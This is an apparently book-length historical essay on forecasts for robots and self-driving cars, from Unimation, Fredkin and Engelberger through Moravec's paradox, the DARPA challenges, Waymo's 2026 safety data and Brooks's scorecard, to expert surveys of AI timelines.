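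Westinghouse bought Unimation in 1983 for $107 million, close to the top of the market. Unimation's large arms were hydraulic, but carmakers were switching to electric arms, which were more precise and did not leak oil. Westinghouse sold the business to the Swiss company Stäubli by the end of the decade.

The slump hurt robot makers much more than robot use, which kept increasing in American factories. Japan, using much the same technology, had more than a quarter of a million robots by 1990. The contraction of the American industry is therefore poor evidence that industrial robots did not work, much as the failure of Lisp machine companies was poor evidence against Lisp programs.

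### Fredkin's and Engelberger's household robots

Edward Fredkin, who directed a large computing laboratory at MIT, said in a talk that somebody could build a useful household robot "almost immediately" (Fredkin and Coles, 1975, *Speaking . . . Robotics*). It would vacuum and wash floors, and its owner would train it by attaching a handle and leading it around the room. Later it would pick up towels and socks. It would also crouch in a dark corner and bark if it saw a burglar.

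Fredkin guessed that a million households would pay $25,000 for a robot, about $150,000 in 2026 money, and that sales over 30 years would exceed a trillion dollars. A trillion dollars would buy 40 million robots at $25,000, or 100 million at $10,000, the price he thought they might eventually reach. In 2005, when the 30 years ended, the only household robots with large sales were vacuum cleaners that cost a few hundred dollars. Fredkin had correctly predicted that floor cleaning would come first, but the vacuum cleaners had brought in less than $1 billion, so his sales forecast was more than a thousand times too high.

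Engelberger had more experience selling robots than anyone else, but his household forecasts were no better. In 1985 he wrote that the technology for a household servant could be ready before the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *At Home With Robots* reports that by 1988 he planned to sell one in 1991 for about $50,000. It would cook, clean bathrooms, shovel snow and repair refrigerators. He expected the price to fall to that of a Volkswagen by 1997.

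Engelberger knew that an earlier wave of personal robots had failed in the mid-1980s ("Everyone went broke"), but he thought they had failed because they did nothing useful. His evidence was mostly about demand. Six companies, including Maytag and Electrolux, had paid for a study, and retired couples told him that a built-in servant would be worth $47,000 to them. Demand did not make the robot easier to build, and no such servant went on sale in the 1990s. His HelpMate, a 350-pound box that carried meals around a hospital in Connecticut, did become a product. It needed no hands and worked in wide, flat corridors.

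### Moravec's paradox

At the workshop where Fredkin spoke, L. Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute predicted that a computer would use "a respectable subset of natural language" in 50 to 100 years. Chatbots could do this by 2022, slightly earlier than he predicted, but no robot in 2026 can be relied on to tidy an unfamiliar house. Together, the two speakers' forecasts had implied that household robots would come first.

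The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The finding that perception and movement proved harder to program than reasoning is called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's main explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so natural selection has had much longer to refine sight and movement. People also use these older skills without knowing how, so they can't give a programmer the steps for recognising a cup the way a mathematician can for a proof. Computers were also too slow. Moravec estimated that matching the retina alone would take about a billion calculations a second, when a typical research computer managed about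 a million. A later explanation is a lack of data, since the internet contains an enormous amount of text but hardly any record of how hard people's fingers press on things.

There are good objections to treating the paradox as a law. Researchers seldom study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. The tasks they do study will therefore tend to be easy for one and hard for the other, even if difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. The usual examples also compare closed reasoning tasks, such as chess, with open physical ones, such as tidying a kitchen. Robots were doing closed physical tasks such as spot welding in the 1960s, while programs failed for decades at open reasoning tasks such as ordinary conversation.

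The evolutionary explanation also gets the order of some advances wrong. Vision evolved long before language, but neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs several years before they could write a coherent essay. Moravec's observation gives no dates, and although it fits hand-written programs well, it is less useful for forecasting what machines can learn from examples.

### Brooks's robots and the Roomba

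Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought in the mid-1980s that Shakey's designers had organised it badly. Shakey's programs worked in sequence, from camera picture to model to plan to movement, so an error in the model could spoil the plan and the movement. Brooks instead built robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. All the layers ran at once, and a higher layer could override a lower one. If a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles.

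Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis walked over rough ground in 1989 without a map or a central plan. Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model, which is close to the maxim that Freddy's builders had followed in Edinburgh. But a robot without any stored model cannot take account of anything it is not currently sensing. To fetch milk from another room, for example, it needs some record of where the refrigerator is. Brooks had shown with his insect-like robots that a robot could do more without a model than most researchers believed, but he had not shown how far the approach could go.

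In 1990 Brooks and two colleagues founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 for about $200. The first models had no map, so they moved in spirals, followed walls and turned away at varying angles after hitting furniture. This method was inefficient but reliable. If the path were completely random, sweeping an area three times the size of the floor would still miss about 5% of the floor (e⁻³), but weekly cleaning would later catch most of what was missed.

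From 2015, iRobot's more expensive robots used a camera to build a map and clean in rows, relying on the kind of internal model that Brooks had done without. The company sold tens of millions of robots but filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after Chinese competitors had taken much of its market.

### Robots that learn to move

Most of the new robots use learned control policies, which are procedures that choose a robot's next movement from what it senses. To train one by imitation, operators guide a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images and joint positions. Errors build up with this method because a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no operator demonstrated, where the network's next prediction is likely to be worse.

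Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries movements and the training program rewards the ones that work. Engineers vary the friction, weights and delays in the simulation so that the learned movements also work on a real machine. This has made walking far more dependable. Hands are harder to train, partly because contact with soft or slippery objects is difficult to simulate.

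Some companies take a network already trained on text and pictures and train it further on robot movements, which lets the robot respond to spoken instructions. General knowledge from the internet helps the robot identify a mug, but it needs physical data to learn how to grip one. That data is scarce, as Tesla's plan for its humanoid robot, Optimus, shows. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (Yi, 2026) reports that the company intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

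### Humanoid robots delivered and promised

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 and another firm 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure for China alone at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). Even the lowest count is nearly three times the number of industrial robots that American factories had in 1982, after two decades of sales.

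The disagreement over counts makes forecasts hard to score. In mid-2026, TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* listed forecasts of 40,000 to 62,500 Chinese humanoids for the whole year. By June, China had reached the bottom of that range according to the highest count, but was less than halfway to it according to the lowest.

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint's breakdown in Yang (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% to guiding visitors and customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. About 4,000 therefore went to factories and warehouses in six months, while companies install more than half a million ordinary industrial robots a year. Agibot, the largest maker, does have groups of humanoids working on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

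UBTECH, another Chinese maker, raised its 2026 target for factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it had to ship at least four times as many in the second half to reach the target.

Tesla has made the largest promises. In July 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected useful robots in low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, but that their hands broke and their AI coped badly with new situations.

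In October Tesla announced that its Fremont factory had made its first production-quality robots, but did not disclose how many. Yi reports that the line's planned capacity is a million a year, and that Musk thought the goal of 20,000 a week was at least another year away. Several hundred a week is only a few percent of that goal. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, gives hands, durability and AI as Musk's reasons for moving customer deliveries to late 2027. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, reports that Musk repeated that date in December without saying how many robots to expect. The new forecast will be harder to score than the old one because it doesn't include a number.

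### How well robots work without an operator

Viewers of a video of a robot folding laundry often cannot tell whether a person is controlling it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the American company Figure, had labels saying that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and one could not be checked. A missing label does not prove that a person was controlling the robot, and the labels are only the makers' own claims.

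Useful work also requires more reliability than a short video can show. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes the chore without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better, so to judge its reliability, buyers would need its maker to publish how often a person has to step in.

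Independent tests of this are scarce, and the better-known ones are from 2025. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of π0, a general control policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on a robot arm in their own laboratory. On average, it got a little over 40% of the way through a task. That was impressive for a policy in an unfamiliar room, but far too low for a product. Newer policies are probably better, though most of the evidence comes from their makers.

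The same year, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, a home robot from the company 1X. NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person controlled it throughout, so the test showed what its body could do but not how well it could work autonomously.

1X has since given NEO better hands, with touch sensors and finer control of force, but Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that it is priced at $20,000, or $499 a month, and that the first American homes are due to receive it at the end of 2026. In October it still relied on an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Customers can now order something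 like the servant Engelberger promised for 1991, at less than half his price, but a person still has to do some of its work by remote control.

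## Forecasts for self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car is easier to build than a robot household servant, because its program only has to control the steering, power and brakes and never has to pick anything up. Even so, 33 years passed between 1987, when a computer first drove a van at motorway speed, and 2020, when a taxi service first let the public ride with nobody at the wheel. In those years, engineers, executives and sceptics made many forecasts about self-driving that specified a date, and most of those dates have passed.

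### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA's 1983 plan for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, part of Strategic Computing, set target speeds for specific years. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, the vehicle was to follow roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and to cross open country at up to 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989. Martin Marietta built it in Denver, on an eight-wheeled chassis with a fibreglass shell full of computers. FlightGlobal reports that the electronics had to be kept in dry ice.

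*Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) explains how the vehicle found the road by its colour. The tarmac was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so the program subtracted each pixel's blue value from its red value and treated pixels below a cut-off as road. It then traced the edge of the road and converted it into points on the ground for the steering to follow. This took just over two seconds per picture, and at top speed the vehicle could travel as much as 18 metres before it had a new picture.

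Choosing the cut-off was harder because the colours changed with the weather and the season. The program sampled pixels from the part of the picture where the road was likely to be, but shadows, potholes and patches of new tarmac distorted the sample. At first it always sampled the same 125 points, and on bends some of these landed on grass. Later it used the previous picture and the vehicle's movement to predict where the road would be.

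The vehicle averaged 3 km/h over one kilometre in 1985. In 1986 it covered about 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, and that October it reached 20 km/h on a stretch without obstacles. It never came close to the planned 80 km/h. It did better against the plan off the road, where it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h from August 1987. However, the engineers had chosen routes without obstacles too small for it to detect, and it still completed only about three quarters of its runs.

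DARPA stopped treating the vehicle as a flagship project at the end of 1987. Trials continued into 1988, and the National Academies date the end of the programme to 1989. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the programme also paid for work on Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles, which became an important foundation for later progress.

### Navlab and the motorway drives

At Carnegie Mellon, Dean Pomerleau replaced the hand-tuned colour rules with a small neural network called ALVINN, which turned a coarse, 960-pixel camera picture into a steering direction. A person drove for a few minutes while the network trained on the pictures and the driver's steering. But a good driver stays in the lane, so the training data had no examples of steering back into it. Pomerleau therefore shifted the pictures sideways, as if the van had drifted, and paired each with the steering that would correct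 the drift.

ALVINN drove at over 80 km/h in 1991, so DARPA's target for road speed was only a year too early, although a different vehicle reached it with a method that few researchers had taken seriously in 1983. But one ALVINN network, trained on a road with tall grass on both sides, had trouble after the grass was cut and turned brown.

Ernst Dickmanns, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had begun work in the early 1980s, "completely independently" of the Americans (Dickmanns 2002). Dyna-Vision describes an early test in which the group's van, VaMoRs, accelerated to about 36 km/h along a painted line. By 1987 it could drive on an empty motorway at nearly 100 km/h. Because its computers were slow, the program predicted where the road's edges would appear and examined only small patches of the picture around those places. This worked because motorways have gentle curves and clear markings.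 Puddles, shadows and dirt could confuse the program, and it did not look for obstacles.

In 1995 a later car from the same group travelled more than 1,600 km from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic, at speeds of up to 175 km/h. It drove itself for about 95% of the distance. That summer Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5 crossed the United States, and a computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles while two researchers worked the pedals.

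The remaining 1.8% came to about 50 miles, in places nobody could list in advance, so it was a mistake to treat 98% as nearly finished. Bar-Hillel had warned about the same mistake in machine translation, where the choices that remained after most of the ambiguity was removed took the most effort.

### The DARPA challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. The army fell far short of it. DARPA tried to attract new ideas by offering prizes for races between driverless vehicles.

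| Race | Course | Vehicles that started | Vehicles that finished | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon), about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanley (Stanford), just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | about 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with traffic | 11 | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon), just over 4 hours |

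Sandstorm got stuck on a bend after seven miles in 2004 and finished second in 2005. Much of its hardware was the same, so most of the improvement in those nineteen months came from software and testing.

Lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead, but every bump tilted them a little. An error of half a degree shifts the measured height of a point 20 metres away by about 17 cm, enough to make flat ground look like a rock. Stanford's team, led by Sebastian Thrun, had the software estimate how much error could have built up between two measurements and report an obstacle only if the difference in height was too large for that error to explain. The team tuned these estimates on ground that a person had already driven over, so it was known to be passable. In the team's tests, a simpler method marked about one in eight patches of passable ground as an obstacle, and the new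 one marked far fewer than one in a thousand.

Stanley's lasers could assess the ground only about 25 metres ahead, too short a distance for high speed. The program therefore sampled the colour of the ground that the lasers had found to be flat and searched for the same colour farther away. The Autonomous Land Vehicle had also searched for road-coloured pixels, but it had to guess where to take its sample. Stanley's lasers continually supplied new, fairly trustworthy samples.

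The 2007 race added junctions, parking and other moving cars, but had no pedestrians or traffic lights. In 2009 Google started a self-driving project, now the company Waymo, and hired Thrun and several other veterans of the races. Within two years its cars had completed ten chosen routes of about 100 miles each in California without the safety driver taking over.

### Robotaxi forecasts from 2012 to 2020

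By the mid-2010s most large carmakers had announced a date. The table lists some of the most prominent forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Nearly right: selected people in Phoenix got rides in 2017, with a safety driver |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several models able to drive themselves by 2020 | Missed; its cars had driver assistance |
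| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced robotaxis without a steering wheel in 2021 | Missed; the programme closed in 2022 |
| BMW, with Intel and Mobileye, 2016 | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Missed; almost none were |
| General Motors (GM), 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Missed; its subsidiary Cruise sold its first driverless rides in 2022, in one city |
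| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years, enough for a million trips a day | Missed; its whole fleet is still several times smaller |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed; there were none |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty forecasts by executives that Brooks gathered in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. Brooks collected the forecasts to illustrate hype, so they are not a fair sample of what engineers believed. The eighteen failures are also not independent, since nearly all of the forecasts depended on somebody solving the same problem in about the same few years.

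The executives were competing for investors and engineers, which gave them reason to name early dates. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's project, was more careful. In March 2016 he said that estimates ranged from three years to thirty and that both were partly right, because the cars would arrive first where the roads and weather were easy and much later elsewhere. Waymo's public service began four and a half years later on the dry, wide streets of suburban Phoenix, and most cities with heavy snow still have no such service. Urmson's range is hard to score, like McCarthy's "five to 500 years", but he also predicted which kinds of places would get the cars first, and people could check that.

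### The retrenchment of 2018 to 2024

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The safety driver was watching a video. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but federal investigators found that the program kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the program discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

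Uber gave its self-driving unit and $400 million to a start-up, Aurora, in 2020, and Lyft sold its own unit the next year. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its work to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, lasted longer. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

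*Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) says sceptics were "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But the order applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024.

Waymo survived partly because it had fewer serious crashes and because its owner could afford to wait. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The loss was about 5% of Alphabet's operating income for the quarter. Ford and GM had much thinner profits and were also paying for the switch to electric cars. Waymo has since relied more on outside money, with a $16 billion funding round in February 2026 and a $5 billion loan in October.

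The slump resembled a small AI winter in that funding and confidence fell after missed promises. But the leading company kept making technical progress, so the number of companies leaving the business was a misleading measure of the technology.

### Rare situations

A self-driving taxi service has to handle whatever happens on the road, including situations its engineers have never seen, while a demonstration only has to work once on a chosen route. Suppose a thousand kinds of unusual situation each occur once in a million miles on average. A car would then meet one of them about every thousand miles. Yet after 1.3 million miles, the distance Google's cars drove in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, about 27% of the kinds (e⁻¹·³) would still not have occurred.

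Brooks met such a situation outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck stood on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past three times, and each time Brooks walked towards it until it backed off. As far as he could tell, it had not registered the man unloading the truck. Eventually it turned round, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thinks a human driver would have understood at once and left.

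A taxi also needs to be far more reliable than a demonstration can show. The longest stretch Dickmanns's car drove without help in 1995 was 158 km (98 miles). American drivers cover about 1.3 million miles for every reported injury, some 13,000 times as far. Most of the situations in which a researcher took over would not have led to an injury, so the true gap was smaller, but still very large.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

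Even a car that is safe enough needs a great deal of driving to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Call this rate r, so r is 0.0000000109 per mile. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, the chance of its covering n miles without a death would be

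(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than that, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%. That requires rn to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3:

n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming no deaths. With one death, reaching the same confidence would take about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

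Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before they sell rides. Someone therefore has to allow the cars onto the road on weaker evidence, and good evidence about deaths comes only from running the service. Safety is much easier to test for injuries. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a requirement of about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

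Engineers also keep changing the software, so miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one. Waymo pools data from all its versions. It argues that researchers have long done the same with features such as automatic braking, and that splitting the data would leave smaller, less informative samples.

### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next, according to Hong. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa began in September. Waymo usually admits people from a waiting list at first, but on 14 October it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles to five of its service areas, according to Lambert (2026)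 in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates, which total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix.

In February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week and had given 20 million in total. The best recent figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides over the whole third quarter fell 3% from the second, probably because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. The cars drove nearly half of their miles that quarter without a passenger.

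Other American services are much smaller. Brooks writes that at the start of 2026 Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and that Tesla's paying customers in Austin still rode with a safety monitor. China has services on Waymo's scale. Baidu, the largest operator there, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025.

### Published safety comparisons

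Waymo publishes data on its cars' crashes alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
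| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |

Most of the difference in the number of injury crashes comes from junctions, where Waymo cars had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end crashes had the smallest percentage reduction, at 48% (88 against 169).

The comparison has weaknesses, though none seems large enough to overturn the result. Some of the human drivers were drunk or drove old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re partly dealt with this by comparing Waymo with recent-model cars, and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Its figures leave out freeways, and its cities have had hardly any snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

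Empty cars might also lower the injury count, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. The number of crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as the number of crashes with injuries, so empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

This evidence does not settle whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. By late October their total had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That is more than the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo gives no separate count of deaths and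 says its cars have not driven enough miles to test for a difference.

The rates are also easy to compare wrongly. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A company that counts its own cars in fatal crashes is measuring the per-car rate, while the RAND rate of deaths per mile is closer to the rate for all cars combined.

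### The people who still help

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from a remote worker in confusing situations. According to Hubbard, they stopped for such help 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, and the rate did not fall from the previous quarter. Brooks writes that Waymo also uses an app to pay people about $20 for small physical tasks, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

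This help can fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a backlog of requests left waiting cars blocking junctions. Waymo paused the service and later changed the software so that its cars would send fewer requests during a power cut. An average of one request every 200 miles is a poor guide to demand on such days, because the requests all have the same cause.

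### Brooks's predictions as a test of a sceptic

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he was reacting to hype that had convinced people, for example, that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his predictions are that something will not happen before a given year.

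| Prediction of 2018 | Not before | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane on a public freeway for driverless cars only | 2021 | None exists |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened a service in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
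| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in a limited area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 | Open |

Brooks predicted how widely robotaxis would spread far more accurately than the executives did, but his dates for the first services were less accurate than theirs. GM had promised robotaxis in big cities for 2019, while Brooks did not expect taxis that could stop anywhere until 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, so GM's date was about five years too early and Brooks's was at least eight years too late.

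Brooks admits that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032. He doesn't count it as a plain miss, because people help the cars and the cars sometimes choose where to pick him up. In 2025 he added a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look complete but depend on people behind the scenes. He has some justification, since in 2018 "self-driving" usually meant that nobody helped. However, he did not mention remote workers in the 2018 prediction, and adding a category after an apparent miss is a generous way to score his own forecast.

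His critics object to the same thing. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a forum thread that calvinfo started, one reader accuses him of "rules lawyering" and points out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. That figure does not answer Brooks, because a disengagement is a moment in testing when the car stops driving itself, and a Waymo that asks for advice is still driving itself. But Brooks also overstated his case. He wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, and California's figures suggest every 200. (They may leave out questions that somebody answers while the car keeps moving.)

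A "not before" prediction can also be right simply because the event never happens. Nobody has seriously tried to build a freeway lane for driverless cars, for example. Brooks took a bigger risk when he predicted that a major city would close a substantial area to human drivers by 2031, because that prediction fails if no city has done so by then.

The next test of Brooks's forecasts is whether Waymo reaches 50 cities by the end of 2027. In January 2026 he thought this unlikely and expected Waymo to have 10 cities by the end of that year. It had 15 by October, ahead of the pace he assumed, but it would still have to more than triple that number in 14 months to reach 50. The result may depend on how people count cities, since Waymo's Phoenix service alone covers parts of several of the country's 100 biggest.

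## How surveys, contests and trend lines have forecast AI since 2012

Brooks reviews his forecasts every January, which few forecasters do. Since 2012, other people have compiled published AI predictions, surveyed thousands of researchers, run forecasting contests with prize money and extended trend lines. Where the results can be scored, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on written tests, above all in mathematics, and overestimated progress in manual work.

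### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early attempt to study AI predictions statistically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group concerned with advanced AI, had two assistants search for predictions made since 1950. They found 257, and 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, such as the middle of a range.

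More than a third of the 95 forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their forecasts. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit people honestly naming a round number when they had little to go on. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the more cynical theory that futurists expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign of it.

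Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, which suggested that expertise didn't help. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published dataset had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument, and the two researchers had apparently read this as a list of experts. A professor of AI who argued from a model would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so the comparison is no evidence either way about whether experts forecast AI better.

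The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in one circle read and argue with each other, so their forecasts contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. The peak at twenty years may reflect the habits of a few circles rather than those of forecasters in general.

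### Surveys of machine learning researchers

Surveys, such as Michie's 1972 poll, largely avoid this problem. Grace and several colleagues have run the largest ones. In 2016 and 2022 they wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 they expanded this to six conferences and journals.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Machines can do all tasks | Machines can do all occupations |
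|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three points, for example the years by which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The forecast years are those in which the average reached 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average reached 10% in 2027.

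The expected wait for machines that could do all tasks fell from 38 years in the second survey, in 2022, to 24 years in the third, a year later, probably mostly because ChatGPT came out between them. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated 2047 as the most recent figure from a large expert survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted. They note that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier, and think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. That seems to overstate the methods' independence, since the people behind them all watch the same AI systems and read each other's forecasts.

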